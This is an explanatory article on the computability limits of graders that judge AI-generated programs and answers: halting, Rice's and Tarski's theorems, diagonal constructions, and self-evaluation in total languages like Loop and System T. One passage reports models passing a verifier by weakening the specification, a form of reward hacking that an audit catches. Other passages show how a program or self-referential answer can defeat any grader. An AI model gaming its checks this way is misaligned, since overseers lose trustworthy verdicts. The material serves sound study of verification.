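# Can a model or grader evaluate arbitrary outputs of its own system?

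## What is being judged, and by what

Many AI systems have one part that produces programs or answers and another part that judges them. For example, a language model writes code, and a test suite, a proof tool or the same model under a different prompt accepts or rejects it. Developers use these verdicts to filter the model's outputs and to train it further. Since the 1930s, computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what programs can compute, has included proofs that no program can carry out certain kinds of judging. Whether those proofs apply to a system that judges its own outputs depends on whether the system meets their exact premises.

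The *generator* is the part of the system that produces outputs, and the *grader* is the procedure that takes an output and returns a verdict on it. For example, in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write small programs in languages that come with a program verifier, a tool that tries to prove a program correct. One of these programs, `Find`, takes a list of whole numbers and a number x, and must return the first position where x occurs, counting from 0, or the length of the list if x does not occur. Its *specification*, the precise statement of what an output must satisfy, requires that the returned position i lie between 0 and the length of the list, that the entry at i be x whenever i is less than the length, and that no entry before i be x.

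A correct `Find` starts at position 0 and steps along the list until it finds x or reaches the end. Suppose the generator also writes two faulty versions. The *stuck* version leaves out the line that adds 1 to i, so it answers correctly when the list is empty or begins with x, and runs forever on every other list. The *thousand-entry* version stops after a thousand entries and returns the length of the list. It is right on every list a tester is likely to type in.

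### Four tasks

"Evaluate its own outputs" can mean four different things here, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

In the *text task*, the grader judges a finite text by a fixed rule about the text itself. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a training method in which one language model both proposes small programming problems and solves them, with Python as the grader. A proposed program qualifies only if it avoids a list of sensitive packages, including `sys` and `shutil`. Ma and colleagues use a text rule to catch models that pass the verifier by weakening the specification. Their audit extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, which exposes any clause that the model weakened, strengthened, dropped or added. A simple loop that reads the text from beginning to end and then stops can do all of this. But the verdict covers only the text.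 A search for the word "shutil" would miss a program that assembles that name from pieces while it runs, and would reject a harmless program that has the word in a comment.

In the *single-run task*, the grader runs a generated program on one input and checks the result. Ordinary testing consists of many single runs. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) gives the usual training reward, which is 1 if the program's output matches the expected output for every input in the test suite and 0 otherwise. For programs that finish, a loop can do this task too, by simulating the program one step at a time and returning the result. If the program never finishes, as with the stuck version of `Find` on the list 4, 7 and x = 7, the loop never ends either, so it can't report that the program will never finish.

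Practical graders therefore set a time limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a minimal test grader that has a default limit of three seconds and gives a reward of 0 to programs that exceed it. This grader always finishes, but it only checks whether a program passes its tests within the limit, so a correct program whose tests need four seconds also gets 0.

In the *all-inputs task*, the grader decides whether a generated program behaves well on every input. `Find` accepts lists of any length, so no finite test suite can cover every input. The thousand-entry version passes any suite of shorter lists. *Absolute Zero* has the same problem when it restricts itself to deterministic programs. Its definition requires a program to return the same output on every run, for all inputs, but its implementation runs the program twice and compares the outputs. A program that behaves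 randomly once in a thousand runs would nearly always pass this check.

If every run finishes, a loop that tries one list after another will eventually find a wrong answer if there is one. But it never runs out of lists, so it never accepts a correct program. If some run does not finish, the loop hangs there. Interleaving the runs, a few steps of each in turn, lets the loop try other lists, but it still cannot show that an unfinished run will never finish.

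The verifier in Ma and colleagues' system instead turns the program and its specification into *proof obligations*, logical statements which together imply that the specification holds on every input, and passes them to an automatic solver. It usually needs annotations to find a proof. For `Find`, one such annotation is "no entry before i equals x", which is true when the loop begins and stays true after each pass. If the proof succeeds, a finite computation has shown that the program meets its specification on infinitely many lists. The program may still be correct if the proof fails, because it may only lack a good annotation.

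A grader that handled the all-inputs task for arbitrary programs would also settle open mathematical questions. *The Limits of Computation* (2026), a Vassar College lecture for students, gives an example using voting machines, which are programs that read a string of votes for two candidates and report whether the first one won. One machine counts correctly, but before counting it takes the number of votes and repeatedly halves it if even, or triples it and adds one if odd, until it reaches 1. The machine is correct on all inputs if and only if that process reaches 1 from every starting number. Nobody knew whether it does at the time of the lecture, in April 2026.

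The *generator task* is to decide whether the generator itself will always produce good outputs. Ma and colleagues' results show how much this differs from the all-inputs task. After training, the share of held-out code-writing problems that ended in a verified program rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written programs with specifications, and from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof, a set built from changes to real Python projects. Each success is a verdict about one program on all its inputs, while the percentages describe the generator's performance on a sample of requests. Even the 100% doesn't establish that the model will write a correct program for the next specification. Conversely, a generator can fail four times in ten even though its grader never accepts a wrong program.

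The generator is a program, so one can treat the generator task as the all-inputs task for one very large program whose inputs are requests and any random choices. The task is hard in practice because the program is a trained network and because "good output" rarely has a specification as precise as the one for `Find`.

### Finishing and deciding

A *total* program finishes with an answer on every input. A *partial* program may run forever on some inputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, the standard class of "partial" computable functions includes the total ones, so "partial" means only that finishing isn't guaranteed. The correct `Find` and the thousand-entry version are both total, although the thousand-entry version is wrong. The stuck version is not total.

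A question with many cases, such as "does program p finish on input n?", is *decidable* if some total program gives the correct yes or no in every case. It is *one-sidedly decidable* (textbooks say "recognisable" or "computably enumerable") if some program returns yes in exactly the cases where the answer is yes, and in the others returns no or runs forever. The step-by-step simulation above shows that the question whether a program finishes on a given input is at least one-sidedly decidable. In 1944 the logician Emil Post pointed out that if one program confirms every yes and a second confirms every no, running them in alternation decides the question, because one of them must eventually stop. A diagonal argument proves that no program can confirm every no for the finishing question.

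A problem is decidable if one procedure can answer every case correctly, so whether it is decidable tells us little about any single case. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineering researcher, stresses in Communications of the ACM that the halting theorem still allows analysers that answer correctly for given programs, and that existing ones do so for very large classes of programs, particularly when programmers add hints. The Vassar lecture makes a related distinction between designing one clean diesel engine, which is an engineering problem, and designing a test that sorts any engine into clean or dirty, which is a regulatory problem. For programs, the theorems apply to the regulatory problem. Someone can write `Find` with care, or prove one particular `Find` correct, without solving that problem.

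### Programs as data

A grader can judge a program only if the program is in a form that another program can read. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) gives such a form for what are now called Turing machines. Each machine is a table of instructions such as "in state 1, on reading a blank, print symbol 1, move right and go to state 2". Turing wrote state 1 as DA, state 2 as DAA, a blank as D and symbol 1 as DC, so this instruction becomes DADDCRDAA. Replacing each letter with a digit (A with 1, C with 2, D with 3, R with 5) gives 313325311. Joining the encoded instructions gives a single whole number from which one can recover the machine.

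Once programs are encoded as numbers, one program can take another as input. Turing then described a *universal* machine, which takes the description of any machine and does what that machine would do. The simulation loop in the single-run task is a universal machine that also outputs a verdict.

Coding also makes it possible to separate what a program says from what it does. Many different texts compute the same function: one can rename a variable, or add a step that adds 5 and another that takes it away again. A *behavioural* property depends only on what a program computes, never on how its text is written, so if one program has the property, every program that computes the same function has it too. "Contains the word shutil" is a property of the text. "Finishes on every input" is behavioural, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes the set of programs that have it as

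$$\mathrm{TOT} = \{\, i : \varphi_i(n)\!\downarrow \text{ for all } n \,\}$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the function that program number i computes and the arrow means that the computation finishes. Satisfying the specification of `Find` is behavioural as well. Running time is not, on this definition, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function.

A program can also obtain its own source text without opening the file that holds it. The Vassar lecture gives programs a function `my_source()` for this, and one example uses it to count the letter "a" in its own text. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto use an instruction called GetSelf, and a program there computes a factorial by fetching its own code and running it on the next smaller number. Neither device lets programs compute anything they couldn't compute without it. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that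 for any total program f that transforms program numbers, there is some program n that behaves exactly like program f(n). If f takes each number n to a program with n written into it as a constant, the theorem gives a program that behaves as though its own number were written into it. A generator that can write arbitrary programs can therefore write one that contains a copy of the grader and runs it on the program's own text, and diagonal arguments use such programs.

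### Good graders and useless ones

Meyer's article in Communications of the ACM divides all cases into desirable ones and violations, then defines the two virtues of a grader. A *sound* grader rejects every violation, and a *complete* grader accepts every desirable case. Either virtue is easy to achieve alone, because a grader that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

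Whether a mistake makes an analysis unsound or incomplete depends on what counts as desirable. Suppose an analyser wrongly marks code as dead, meaning that the program can never reach it. In a style checker that warns about dead code, this is a false alarm, and the checker is incomplete. In a compiler that deletes dead code, the same mistake leads the compiler to delete code the program needs, and the analysis is unsound. For `Find`, the desirable programs are those that satisfy the specification on every list, and all others are violations.

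By that standard, a test suite with correct expected outputs and no time limit rejects no correct `Find`, but it is unsound because it accepts the thousand-entry version. With a three-second limit, it also rejects some correct programs. A verifier is designed to be sound but is incomplete, since it rejects correct programs whose annotations are too weak. Meyer thinks this is usually the better choice because a missed error does more damage than a false alarm, but adds from experience that people stop using a tool that gives too many false alarms.

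A grader should also always return a verdict. The simulation loop, used to grade the claim "this program finishes on this input", is sound because it accepts no program that runs forever, and complete because it accepts every program that stops. But on some programs it never returns a verdict. A grader decides a question if it is sound and complete and always returns a verdict.

### Impossible or only expensive

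Let L be the set of programs the generator can write, and P the property that makes one of them good. An ideal grader is a program that halts on every input and accepts a member of L exactly when it has P. If no such program exists, the job is *impossible*, and faster computers, longer waits and better training make no difference. If one exists but needs too much time or memory, the job is only *infeasible*. For example, a loop a few lines long could check `Find` on every list of ten entries, with entries and x each drawn from 256 values and a step limit on each run, but it would need about 3 × 10²⁶ runs, which would take ten billion years at a billion runs a second.

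The answer can depend on whether L contains every program or only the total ones, and on whether P concerns a program's text, one run or its behavior on all inputs. It can also depend on whether the generator's language could express the grader, whether the grader may answer "unknown", and whether it receives evidence along with the program. The problem is to find out which combinations of task, generator and grader are impossible and which only take a lot of computation.

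## How the diagonal argument defeats a grader

The simplest grader to defeat is one that predicts whether programs finish. Take programs that need no input, and count a program as good if it finishes. Suppose someone has written a grader G that always finishes and is right about every program. Anyone who has the text of G can then write a program d that works in three steps:

1. d obtains its own source text.
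2. d runs G on that text and waits for the verdict.
3. If G accepts, d goes into an endless loop. If G rejects, d stops.

Since G always finishes, d always gets to step 3. If G accepts d, d loops forever, so G has accepted a program that never finishes. If G rejects d, d stops, so G has rejected a program that finishes. Either way G is wrong about d, so no grader can both always finish and be right about every program.

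The computer scientist Strachey (1965) published this argument in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, using a two-line program P. Turing had explained a proof to Strachey in a railway carriage in 1953, but Strachey forgot the details and worried that the proof must be long or complicated.

For any actual G, d does one definite thing, so d itself is not paradoxical. A person or a second grader can find out what d does by running G on d and reversing the verdict. Suppose someone adds a line to G that reverses its verdict on d. The new grader is right about d, but someone can now write a program d′ that contains the new grader in place of the old one, and the new grader is wrong about d′. The same construction works against every later patch.

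The argument also works when d finishes on every list. Let G judge whether programs meet the specification of `Find`, and let d take a list and a number x. First, d runs G on d's own source. If G accepts, d returns the length of the list plus one, which the specification never allows. If G rejects, d runs the correct `Find`. G is wrong about d in both cases.

### Flipping the diagonal of a table

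Suppose that programs take a whole number as input and that the table below lists the first three in some numbering. Each entry records what a program does on an input. The argument is named after the table's diagonal, in bold, where program n runs on the number n.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (always stops) | **stops** | stops | stops |
| Program 2 (stops on even numbers only) | loops | **stops** | loops |
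| Program 3 (never stops) | loops | loops | **loops** |
| Diagonal, flipped | loops | loops | stops |

The last row differs from program 1 on input 1, program 2 on input 2 and program 3 on input 3, so none of the three programs behaves that way. The full table has a row for every program and a column for every number. Its flipped diagonal differs from every row in at least one column, so no program behaves that way.

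But a perfect grader would make such a program easy to write. Suppose G can decide whether any given program finishes on any given input. On input n, program d uses G to check whether program n finishes on n, then does the opposite, looping forever if program n finishes and stopping if it doesn't. The row for d would be the flipped diagonal, which no program can have, so G cannot exist. Program d never fetches its own source, and it checks itself only when its input is its own number.

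Georg Cantor invented the method in 1891 to compare the sizes of infinite sets, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008). Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, treats Cantor's theorem, the halting theorem and the liar paradox as cases of one scheme, building on work that F. William Lawvere published in 1969. Write f(t, s) for the table entry of program s on input t, and α for the operation that flips an entry. The flipped diagonal is g(t) = α(f(t, t)). If some program k had g as its row, then

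$$f(k,k) = g(k) = \alpha(f(k,k))$$

and α would leave the entry f(k, k) unchanged. A flip changes every entry, so there is no such k.

Yanofsky also points out that the flipped entries needn't lie on the diagonal, as long as every row has at least one. In the table above, we can flip program 2 on input 1, program 3 on input 2 and program 1 on input 3. The result is "stops, stops, loops", which again matches none of the three rows. So refusing questions about programs run on their own numbers would not help G.

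### The halting theorem and the recursion theorem

The *halting theorem* is the general result that no program can always finish and correctly answer, for every program p and every input n, whether p finishes on n. Each pair has a definite answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes these answers as a function h(p, n), which is 1 if p finishes on n and 0 if it doesn't, and by the theorem no program computes h.

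The version of d that needs no input can get its own source through Kleene's theorem of 1938, now called the *recursion theorem*. In its most useful form, the theorem says that for every program f with two inputs there is a program number n such that, for all y,

$$\varphi_n(y) \simeq f(n, y)$$

The sign ≃ means the two sides give the same result or both run forever. So program n behaves as f does when f receives n as its first input.

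To prove this, let s(x, z) be the number of the program made by replacing the first input of program x with the constant z. This replacement only requires editing text, so a program that always finishes can compute s. Now let e be the number of the program that, on inputs x and y, computes f(s(x, x), y), and let n = s(e, e). Program n on input y does what program e does on inputs e and y, by the definition of s. Program e on those inputs computes f(s(e, e), y), by the definition of e, and this is f(n, y).

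To get d, let f(x, y) be the instruction "run G on program x, loop if G accepts, and stop if G rejects". The theorem then gives a program d that follows this instruction with itself as x. The same method gives a program that prints its own number whatever its input, and one that stops if its input is its own number and loops otherwise.

### From finishing to every behavioural property

*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the limit from whether a program finishes to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. No program that always finishes can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

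The standard proof is a *reduction*: it shows how to turn a decider for P into a decider for finishing. Consider a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose first that it lacks P. Choose some program a that has P. Given any program p and input n, write a program w that does the following on an input y:

1. Run p on n and ignore the result.
2. Run a on y and return the result.

If p finishes on n, then w always reaches its second step and computes the same function as a. Since P is behavioural, w has P too. If p never finishes on n, then w runs forever on every input, so it lacks P. A grader that decided P could therefore be used on w to determine whether p finishes on n, which would contradict the halting theorem. Writing w takes only text editing and doesn't require running p. If the program that runs forever does have P, the same proof works for the property of lacking P, because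 a decider for one is a decider for the other.

For the specification of `Find`, a is the correct `Find`, and w is the same program with an unrelated computation in front. Since w is correct only if that computation finishes, a perfect grader for even this one specification would have to decide whether any given computation finishes.

Yanofsky gives a second proof that is closer to the construction of d. Suppose a decider for P exists. Pick a program a that has P and a program b that lacks it. We can then use the decider to compute a transformation h that sends every program with P to b and every program without P to a. By the recursion theorem, some program n behaves exactly like h(n). But exactly one of n and h(n) has P, which is impossible because P depends only on a program's behaviour.

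The theorem applies to questions about a program's behaviour, such as whether it adds correctly or always returns an output. People rely on the theorem in several arguments that nobody can verify AI systems. It doesn't apply to questions about a program's text or running time, which don't count as behaviour. For example, a grader can find out whether a program stops within five steps on a given input by running it for five steps.

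### What the proof assumes

The argument against G has five premises:

- G always finishes.
- G must be right about every program.
- The generator's language can run G and act on its verdict.
- Good and bad behaviour are both available in that language.
- A program can obtain its own source.

Dropping either of the first two means accepting a weaker grader. The other three concern the language that the generator writes in.

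If G may run forever, it never has to be wrong. Suppose that every verdict G returns is right. Then G returns no verdict on d, because both verdicts would be wrong. So d waits at its second step forever. This reasoning shows that d never finishes, even though G never returns that verdict. The simulation loop is a grader of this kind. Together with Post's result, the halting theorem implies that no program can confirm every case of running forever.

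A grader that only has to be right about some programs can exclude d, or return "unknown" on it. In a footnote to the 1936 paper, Turing remarked that one can often show that whole classes of machines are "satisfactory" (they print digits forever), even though no general process identifies all such machines. Turing also considered the infinite list of correct verdicts, one for each machine number. As far as Turing knew, people might be able to work out any given stretch of the list, but they would eventually need "an essentially new method" to go further.

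Limiting the length of programs makes their behavior decidable only up to a point. In Stanford University's *Problem Set 9*, students consider the problem of deciding whether a Turing machine program of at most n lines accepts a given string. The problem is decidable when n is 0, 1 or 2, but becomes undecidable at some larger n, because a universal machine has a fixed number of lines and can imitate any other machine when given that machine's description as part of its input. A method for deciding which strings this one program accepts would therefore decide the same for every program.

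If the generator's language cannot run G, nobody can write d in it. Suppose the generator writes only programs that add and multiply their inputs and whole-number constants, with no loops or branches. Each program computes a polynomial, so a grader can check whether it computes the required polynomial on all inputs by multiplying everything out and comparing coefficients. This grader always finishes and is never wrong. It escapes the argument because it needs loops and comparisons, which the generator's programs don't have. Other total languages are much richer, and it is harder to determine which graders they can express.

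If the generator has never seen G's code, it is less likely to write d, and G might make fewer mistakes on the programs it actually grades. But G still can't be right about every program, because d is a program in the generator's language and G is wrong about it.

The program must also be able to do the opposite of G's verdict. If a program runs G on its own source, then stops if G accepts and loops if G rejects, either verdict is correct. The diagonal argument would therefore fail in a language where programs could run G but could only behave in line with its verdict.

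The diagonal argument requires that both good and bad behaviour be possible, because otherwise one fixed verdict is always right. If every program in a language finishes, a grader that accepts everything is always right about whether a program in that language finishes. In Yanofsky's scheme, the entries in the table then have only one possible value, so there is no other value to flip them to. But the same language may contain both correct and incorrect versions of `Find`, and knowing that every program finishes doesn't help a grader tell them apart.

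The premise that programs can obtain their own source text is the hardest to drop, because the recursion theorem works even in a sandbox that stops programs from opening their own files. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the proof requires only a numbering of programs and the operation s, which writes a constant into a program. Many languages too weak to run G have both, so a restriction that protects a grader usually limits what programs can compute with their source rather than their access to it.

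### Answers that mention the verdict

A plain text can defeat a grader if the text's correctness depends on the grader's verdict, even though the text can't run the grader and do the opposite. Suppose a language model is asked "Will the grader accept your answer to this question?", and the grader should accept exactly the true answers. If the model answers "no", the answer is false if the grader accepts it and true if the grader rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. The sentence "the grader will reject this answer" has the same effect. The answer "yes" is true if the grader accepts it and false if the grader rejects it, so either verdict is correct.

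In this case the standard itself reverses the grader's verdict. It requires the grader to accept the answer if and only if the grader rejects it, and no verdict meets that requirement. A grader with unlimited time would fail too, and so would a panel of human experts if the answer were about the panel's verdict. Program d, by contrast, defeats only graders that a program can run. A second grader, judging after the first has finished, can evaluate both d and the text correctly.

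A filter for phrases like "this answer" would not catch every text that refers to itself. *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic* distinguishes between sentences that refer to themselves by name and sentences that do so by description. Its example of the second kind, in the style of the logician Alfred Tarski, is a sentence about the only sentence in bold italics on page 5, and that sentence is itself the one in bold italics. Similarly, "the grader will reject the last answer in this file" refers to itself, and so causes a problem for the grader, only when it is the last answer in the file.

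Two answers can also create the contradiction together. Let answer A be "the grader will accept answer B" and answer B be "the grader will reject answer A". If the grader accepts A, it must also accept B for A to be true, but then B is false. If it rejects A, then B is true and the grader must accept B, which makes A true. This is a version of the postcard paradox, in which the front of a card reads "the sentence on the back is true" and the back reads "the sentence on the front is false".

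Such sentences are often harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of Nixon and Jones, who each comment on the truth of the other's statements about Watergate. A contradiction arises only if Nixon's other statements are evenly split between true and false. Similarly, suppose one answer in a batch of five is "the grader will reject most of the answers in this batch." The answer is true if the grader rejects three or four of the others, and false if it rejects one or none. If the grader rejects exactly two of the others, either verdict on this answer is wrong, because rejecting it makes it true and accepting it makes it false. So one can't always tell from an answer's text alone whether a correct verdict exists.

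Adding a third verdict helps if it isn't a claim about the answer. A grader that returns "unknown" on "the grader will reject this answer" avoids giving a false verdict, but it fails to reject a sentence that its verdict has made false. If the third verdict is a judgement such as "meaningless", the contradiction returns. Yanofsky discusses a sentence that describes itself as false or meaningless. If the sentence is meaningless, then its description of itself is true, so it is not meaningless.

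### Tarski's theorem on truth

Tarski's theorem makes this precise for mathematical languages. Tarski required any adequate notion of truth to satisfy what logicians now call Schema T. For every sentence φ, with ⟨φ⟩ as the number that codes it,

$$\varphi \leftrightarrow T\langle\varphi\rangle$$

Under Schema T, a sentence φ holds exactly when "φ is true" holds. By Tarski's theorem, any theory that contains ordinary arithmetic and all instances of Schema T is inconsistent.

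The proof needs a sentence that refers to itself, and the *diagonal lemma* supplies one. The lemma does for sentences what the recursion theorem does for programs. For every formula with one free variable, there is a sentence provably equivalent to the statement that its own code number satisfies the formula. For the formula "x is not true", the lemma gives a sentence λ with λ ↔ ¬T⟨λ⟩. Schema T gives λ ↔ T⟨λ⟩. Together they imply that λ is true if and only if it is not.

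Suppose a generator outputs sentences of arithmetic, and a grader should accept exactly the true ones. Arithmetic can code each run of a program as a number, so its sentences can describe a grader even though they appear to be only about numbers. If the grader is a program, some arithmetical formula is true of exactly the sentences it accepts. If the grader were always right, this formula would satisfy Schema T. But the diagonal lemma produces a sentence of arithmetic equivalent to "the grader does not accept this sentence", which contradicts Schema T. So no program accepts exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Tarski's theorem is stronger, because it shows that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of true sentences, even a formula that doesn't correspond to any program. Gödel's theorem comes from a similar sentence about provability.

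Tarski's own solution was a hierarchy of languages. A base language has no word for truth. A second language can call sentences of the base language true or false, a third can do so for sentences of the first two, and so on. Each grader in such a hierarchy would judge only answers that do not mention its own verdicts or those of graders above it. No answer could then state that its own grader will reject it. But the hierarchy also rules out many harmless statements. In Kripke's example, Nixon's statement would have to be on a higher level than Jones's and Jones's on a higher level than Nixon's, so the two could not both exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most people now find explicit hierarchies too drastic for this reason.

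### Texts under a fixed decidable rule

The diagonal argument does not defeat a grader that applies a fixed decidable rule to a text, because the program that decides the rule is itself a perfect grader. Suppose the rule is that the answer must be the number 408. The grader rejects "the grader will reject this answer" because it is not 408. The rejection makes the sentence true, but the rule does not require the answer to be true. Similarly, a grader that counts words can correctly reject the self-referential sentence "this sentence contains four words" because it contains five.

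*Problem Set 9*, from Stanford University, gives students a false proof that no program can decide whether a text is valid C++, meaning that it obeys the language's grammar. The proof's counterexample is a program that passes its own source to a validity checker. If the checker accepts, the program goes to a line that is not valid C++, and if the checker rejects, it goes to a valid line. The program resembles d but creates no contradiction, because the invalid line is in its text whichever way it would go. The text is therefore invalid, and the checker correctly rejects it. The verdict can affect what the program does next, but not the text that the checker read.

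The rule has to be decidable. Turing showed how to write, for any machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints a 0. No program can decide for every machine whether it ever prints a 0, so no program can decide for every formula whether it is provable, even though the rules of proof are fixed and no formula has to mention a grader. Checking a finished proof is much easier, because a program can confirm line by line that each step follows the rules.

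## What total languages change

The halting argument applies only to languages in which programs can run forever. In a *total language*, every program halts on every input, so the halting problem does not arise. But diagonal arguments still show that there are limits to what a grader can determine about the programs' outputs.

### Loops with a fixed number of passes

*The complexity of loop programs* (Meyer and Ritchie, 1967) describes a very small total language. Its programs change whole numbers stored in registers. Three of its instructions copy one register into another, add 1 to a register, and set a register to 0. The other two, LOOP X and END, enclose a block of code that runs as many times as the number in X when the loop begins, even if the block changes X. For example, a loop over X that adds 1 to X on each pass doubles X and then stops.

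Loop programs can add, multiply, find the xth prime number, and do nearly all the arithmetic found outside computability theory. They compute exactly the *primitive recursive* functions, which are those you can build from a few trivial functions, such as adding 1, by substituting functions into each other and by recursion that computes f(y + 1) from y and f(y).

With lists coded as numbers, `Find` is easy to write this way because its main loop needs one pass for each entry. The stuck version, which leaves out the line that adds 1 to i, now finishes. On the list 4, 7 with x = 7, it makes two passes and returns 0 instead of running forever, so a single test run catches the error. The thousand-entry version is still as easy to write and as hard to catch as before.

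The text of a Loop program also gives an upper limit on its running time. Meyer and Ritchie start with a function f₀ that adds 1 or 2 to its input, and get each later function by repeating the one before it:

$$f_{n+1}(x) = \underbrace{f_n(f_n(\cdots f_n}_{x\ \text{times}}(1)\cdots))$$

For positive x, f₁(x) is 2x, f₂(x) is 2ˣ, and f₃(x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. If a program has k instructions and its loops are nested at most n deep, its running time is at most fₙ applied k times to its largest input. The doubling program has three instructions and one loop, so on input 5 the limit is 5 doubled three times, or 40 steps. It takes only 5 steps, since Meyer and Ritchie count only the instructions that change registers.

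These limits soon become too large to be useful. Meyer and Ritchie remark that a program whose running time has no limit smaller than f₇ might as well contain an infinite loop, because on inputs above 2 it would outlast the Milky Way. A practical grader therefore needs a time limit even when every program is total.

### Why a total language cannot evaluate itself

To do the single-run task, a grader needs an *evaluator*, a program u that takes a program's code x and an input y and returns that program's output, u(x, y). Logicians call the function that u computes a *universal function* for the language. A programmer can easily write a Python evaluator for Loop programs, and it will always finish, but no Loop program can evaluate all Loop programs.

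Suppose u were a Loop program. Then there would also be a Loop program for

$$p(x) = u(x,x) + 1$$

which copies its input, runs u and adds 1. Let p also stand for this program's code. Since u returns the right output for every Loop program, u(p, p) = p(p). The definition of p then gives

$$p(p) = u(p,p) + 1 = p(p) + 1$$

and no number equals itself plus one. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, point out that the same proof works for any class of total functions that can express a step like "add 1". The class must also let a program use its input twice, which nearly every programming language does.

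The proof depends on p finishing. Python programs can run forever, so in Python the same equation only means that p never finishes when run on its own code. Python can therefore have an evaluator written in Python.

A grader that answers yes or no has the same limit. Suppose a Loop program G could decide whether any Loop program returns 0 on any given input. We could then write a Loop program D that runs G to check whether program x returns 0 on input x, and returns 1 if G answers yes and 0 if G answers no. G would be wrong about D when D is given its own code as input. A Python grader can answer correctly every time by running the program. The argument doesn't apply to the Python grader because no Loop program can run it and reverse its answer.

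With the Python evaluator as u, p finishes on every input, but no Loop program computes the same function. If we added an instruction to Loop that runs this evaluator, the larger language would still be total and could compute p. By the same proof, though, it could not contain an evaluator for itself. We could write that evaluator in a third language, and so on.

This process never reaches a language that contains every total program. Suppose a total program u could evaluate every total computable function from its code. Then p(x) = u(x, x) + 1 would be total and computable, so u would have to evaluate it too, which leads to the same contradiction. The evaluator for Loop programs avoids this only because its p is not a Loop program. A single total language can therefore have a total evaluator in a stronger language, but the set of all total computable functions has no total evaluator in any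 language. A universal machine can run them all, but it also runs programs that never finish. Restricting a generator to a total language that a grader can evaluate therefore excludes some total programs as well as all the partial ones.

### Gödel's System T

Some total languages are much stronger than the Loop language. One is *System T*, which Kurt Gödel introduced in 1958 while studying the consistency of arithmetic. It has a type of whole numbers and, for any two types, a type of functions from one to the other. Its programs can add 1, define and apply functions, and use primitive recursion, which in System T can produce functions as well as numbers.

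Ackermann's function shows how much this adds. The textbook chapter *System T of Higher-Order Recursion* defines it by recursion on two inputs, m and n. When m is 0, A(m, n) is n + 1. When m is positive, A(m, 0) is A(m − 1, 1), and for positive n, A(m, n) is A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)).

The recursion always finishes, because in each recursive call either m gets smaller, or m stays the same and n gets smaller. A(4, 2) is already about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, and the function grows too fast for any Loop program to compute. System T can define A because it can treat A with its first input fixed at m as a single object, a function of n. Applying that function n times, starting from A(m, 1), gives A(m + 1, n), so one recursion on m produces all of these functions.

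According to Harper's *A Programming Problem* (2008), System T can compute exactly those functions from numbers to numbers that are provably total in Heyting arithmetic, a constructive version of ordinary arithmetic.

A *self-evaluator* for System T would be a System T program r that takes the code of any System T program and returns the code of its result. In a note accompanying *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016), the mathematician Andrej Bauer proved that no self-evaluator exists if the codes are numbers that spell out each program's text. Brown (2024), in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, lists the three helper programs that the proof needs, all of which System T can express:

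- *quote* turns a number into the code of that number.
- *unquote* turns the code of a number back into the number.
- *apply* turns the codes of a program and an input into the code of the program applied to that input.

Now take any System T function f from numbers to numbers, and define

$$g(x) = f(\mathrm{unquote}(r(\mathrm{apply}(x,\mathrm{quote}(x)))))$$

Let c be the code of g. On input c, the program g first uses *apply* to make the code of the expression g(c). The self-evaluator r turns that into the code of the expression's result, and *unquote* gives the result itself. Therefore

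$$g(c) = f(g(c))$$

The number g(c) is a *fixed point* of f, which means f leaves it unchanged. So a self-evaluator would give every System T function from numbers to numbers a fixed point. The successor function, which adds 1, has none, so r cannot exist.

Whether a self-evaluator exists depends on how programs are coded. Brown describes a coding that represents each program by the code of its result. A program that returns its input unchanged is then a self-evaluator, because coding a program already involves evaluating it. Bauer's proof fails for this coding because no System T program can compute *apply*, which would have to evaluate g(c) before it could produce the code of g(c).

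In a thesis on self-interpreters, Verkleij extends Bauer's argument to self-recognisers, which turn a program's code back into the program. The extended proof covers a wide family of typed total languages and requires that the codes of all programs have the same type. Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg's 2016 self-interpreter, written in a different total language, gives the codes different types.

An evaluator for System T can exist in a stronger total language. Harper shows that one exists in Jean-Yves Girard's *System F*, and in 2008 gave other researchers the puzzle of writing it. Harper thought the puzzle was hard because the evaluator must itself be visibly total, and a proof that it always finishes must cover every termination proof that Heyting arithmetic can express.

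### Evaluation with fuel

A System T program can evaluate other System T programs if someone tells it how much work to do. *Fuel* is a number given to an interpreter as a limit on its work. Brown wrote a *fuelled self-reducer*, a System T program r that takes an amount of fuel k along with the code of a program e. Writing ⌜e⌝ for the code of e and nf(e) for its fully simplified form, the definition requires that

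$$r(k,\ulcorner e\urcorner) = \ulcorner \mathrm{nf}(e)\urcorner \quad\text{for every } k \ge F(e)$$

where F(e) is the amount of fuel that e needs. Brown measures fuel in simplification steps.

To rule out a trivial solution, the requirement covers every k from F(e) upwards. If r had to work for only one exact amount of fuel, we could define F(e) as the code of the answer, and r could return its fuel.

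Brown's slides, *A Fuelled Self-Reducer For System T* (2025), show how the reducer works. It represents a program as a tree and has a procedure for carrying out one step of simplification:

- A function applied to an argument becomes the function's body with the argument filled in.
- A recursion on 0 becomes its starting value.
- A recursion on t + 1 becomes the recursion's step function applied to the recursion on t.

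The reducer repeats this procedure as many times as the fuel allows. System T can express the repetition because the number of passes is fixed in advance, as in a Loop program.

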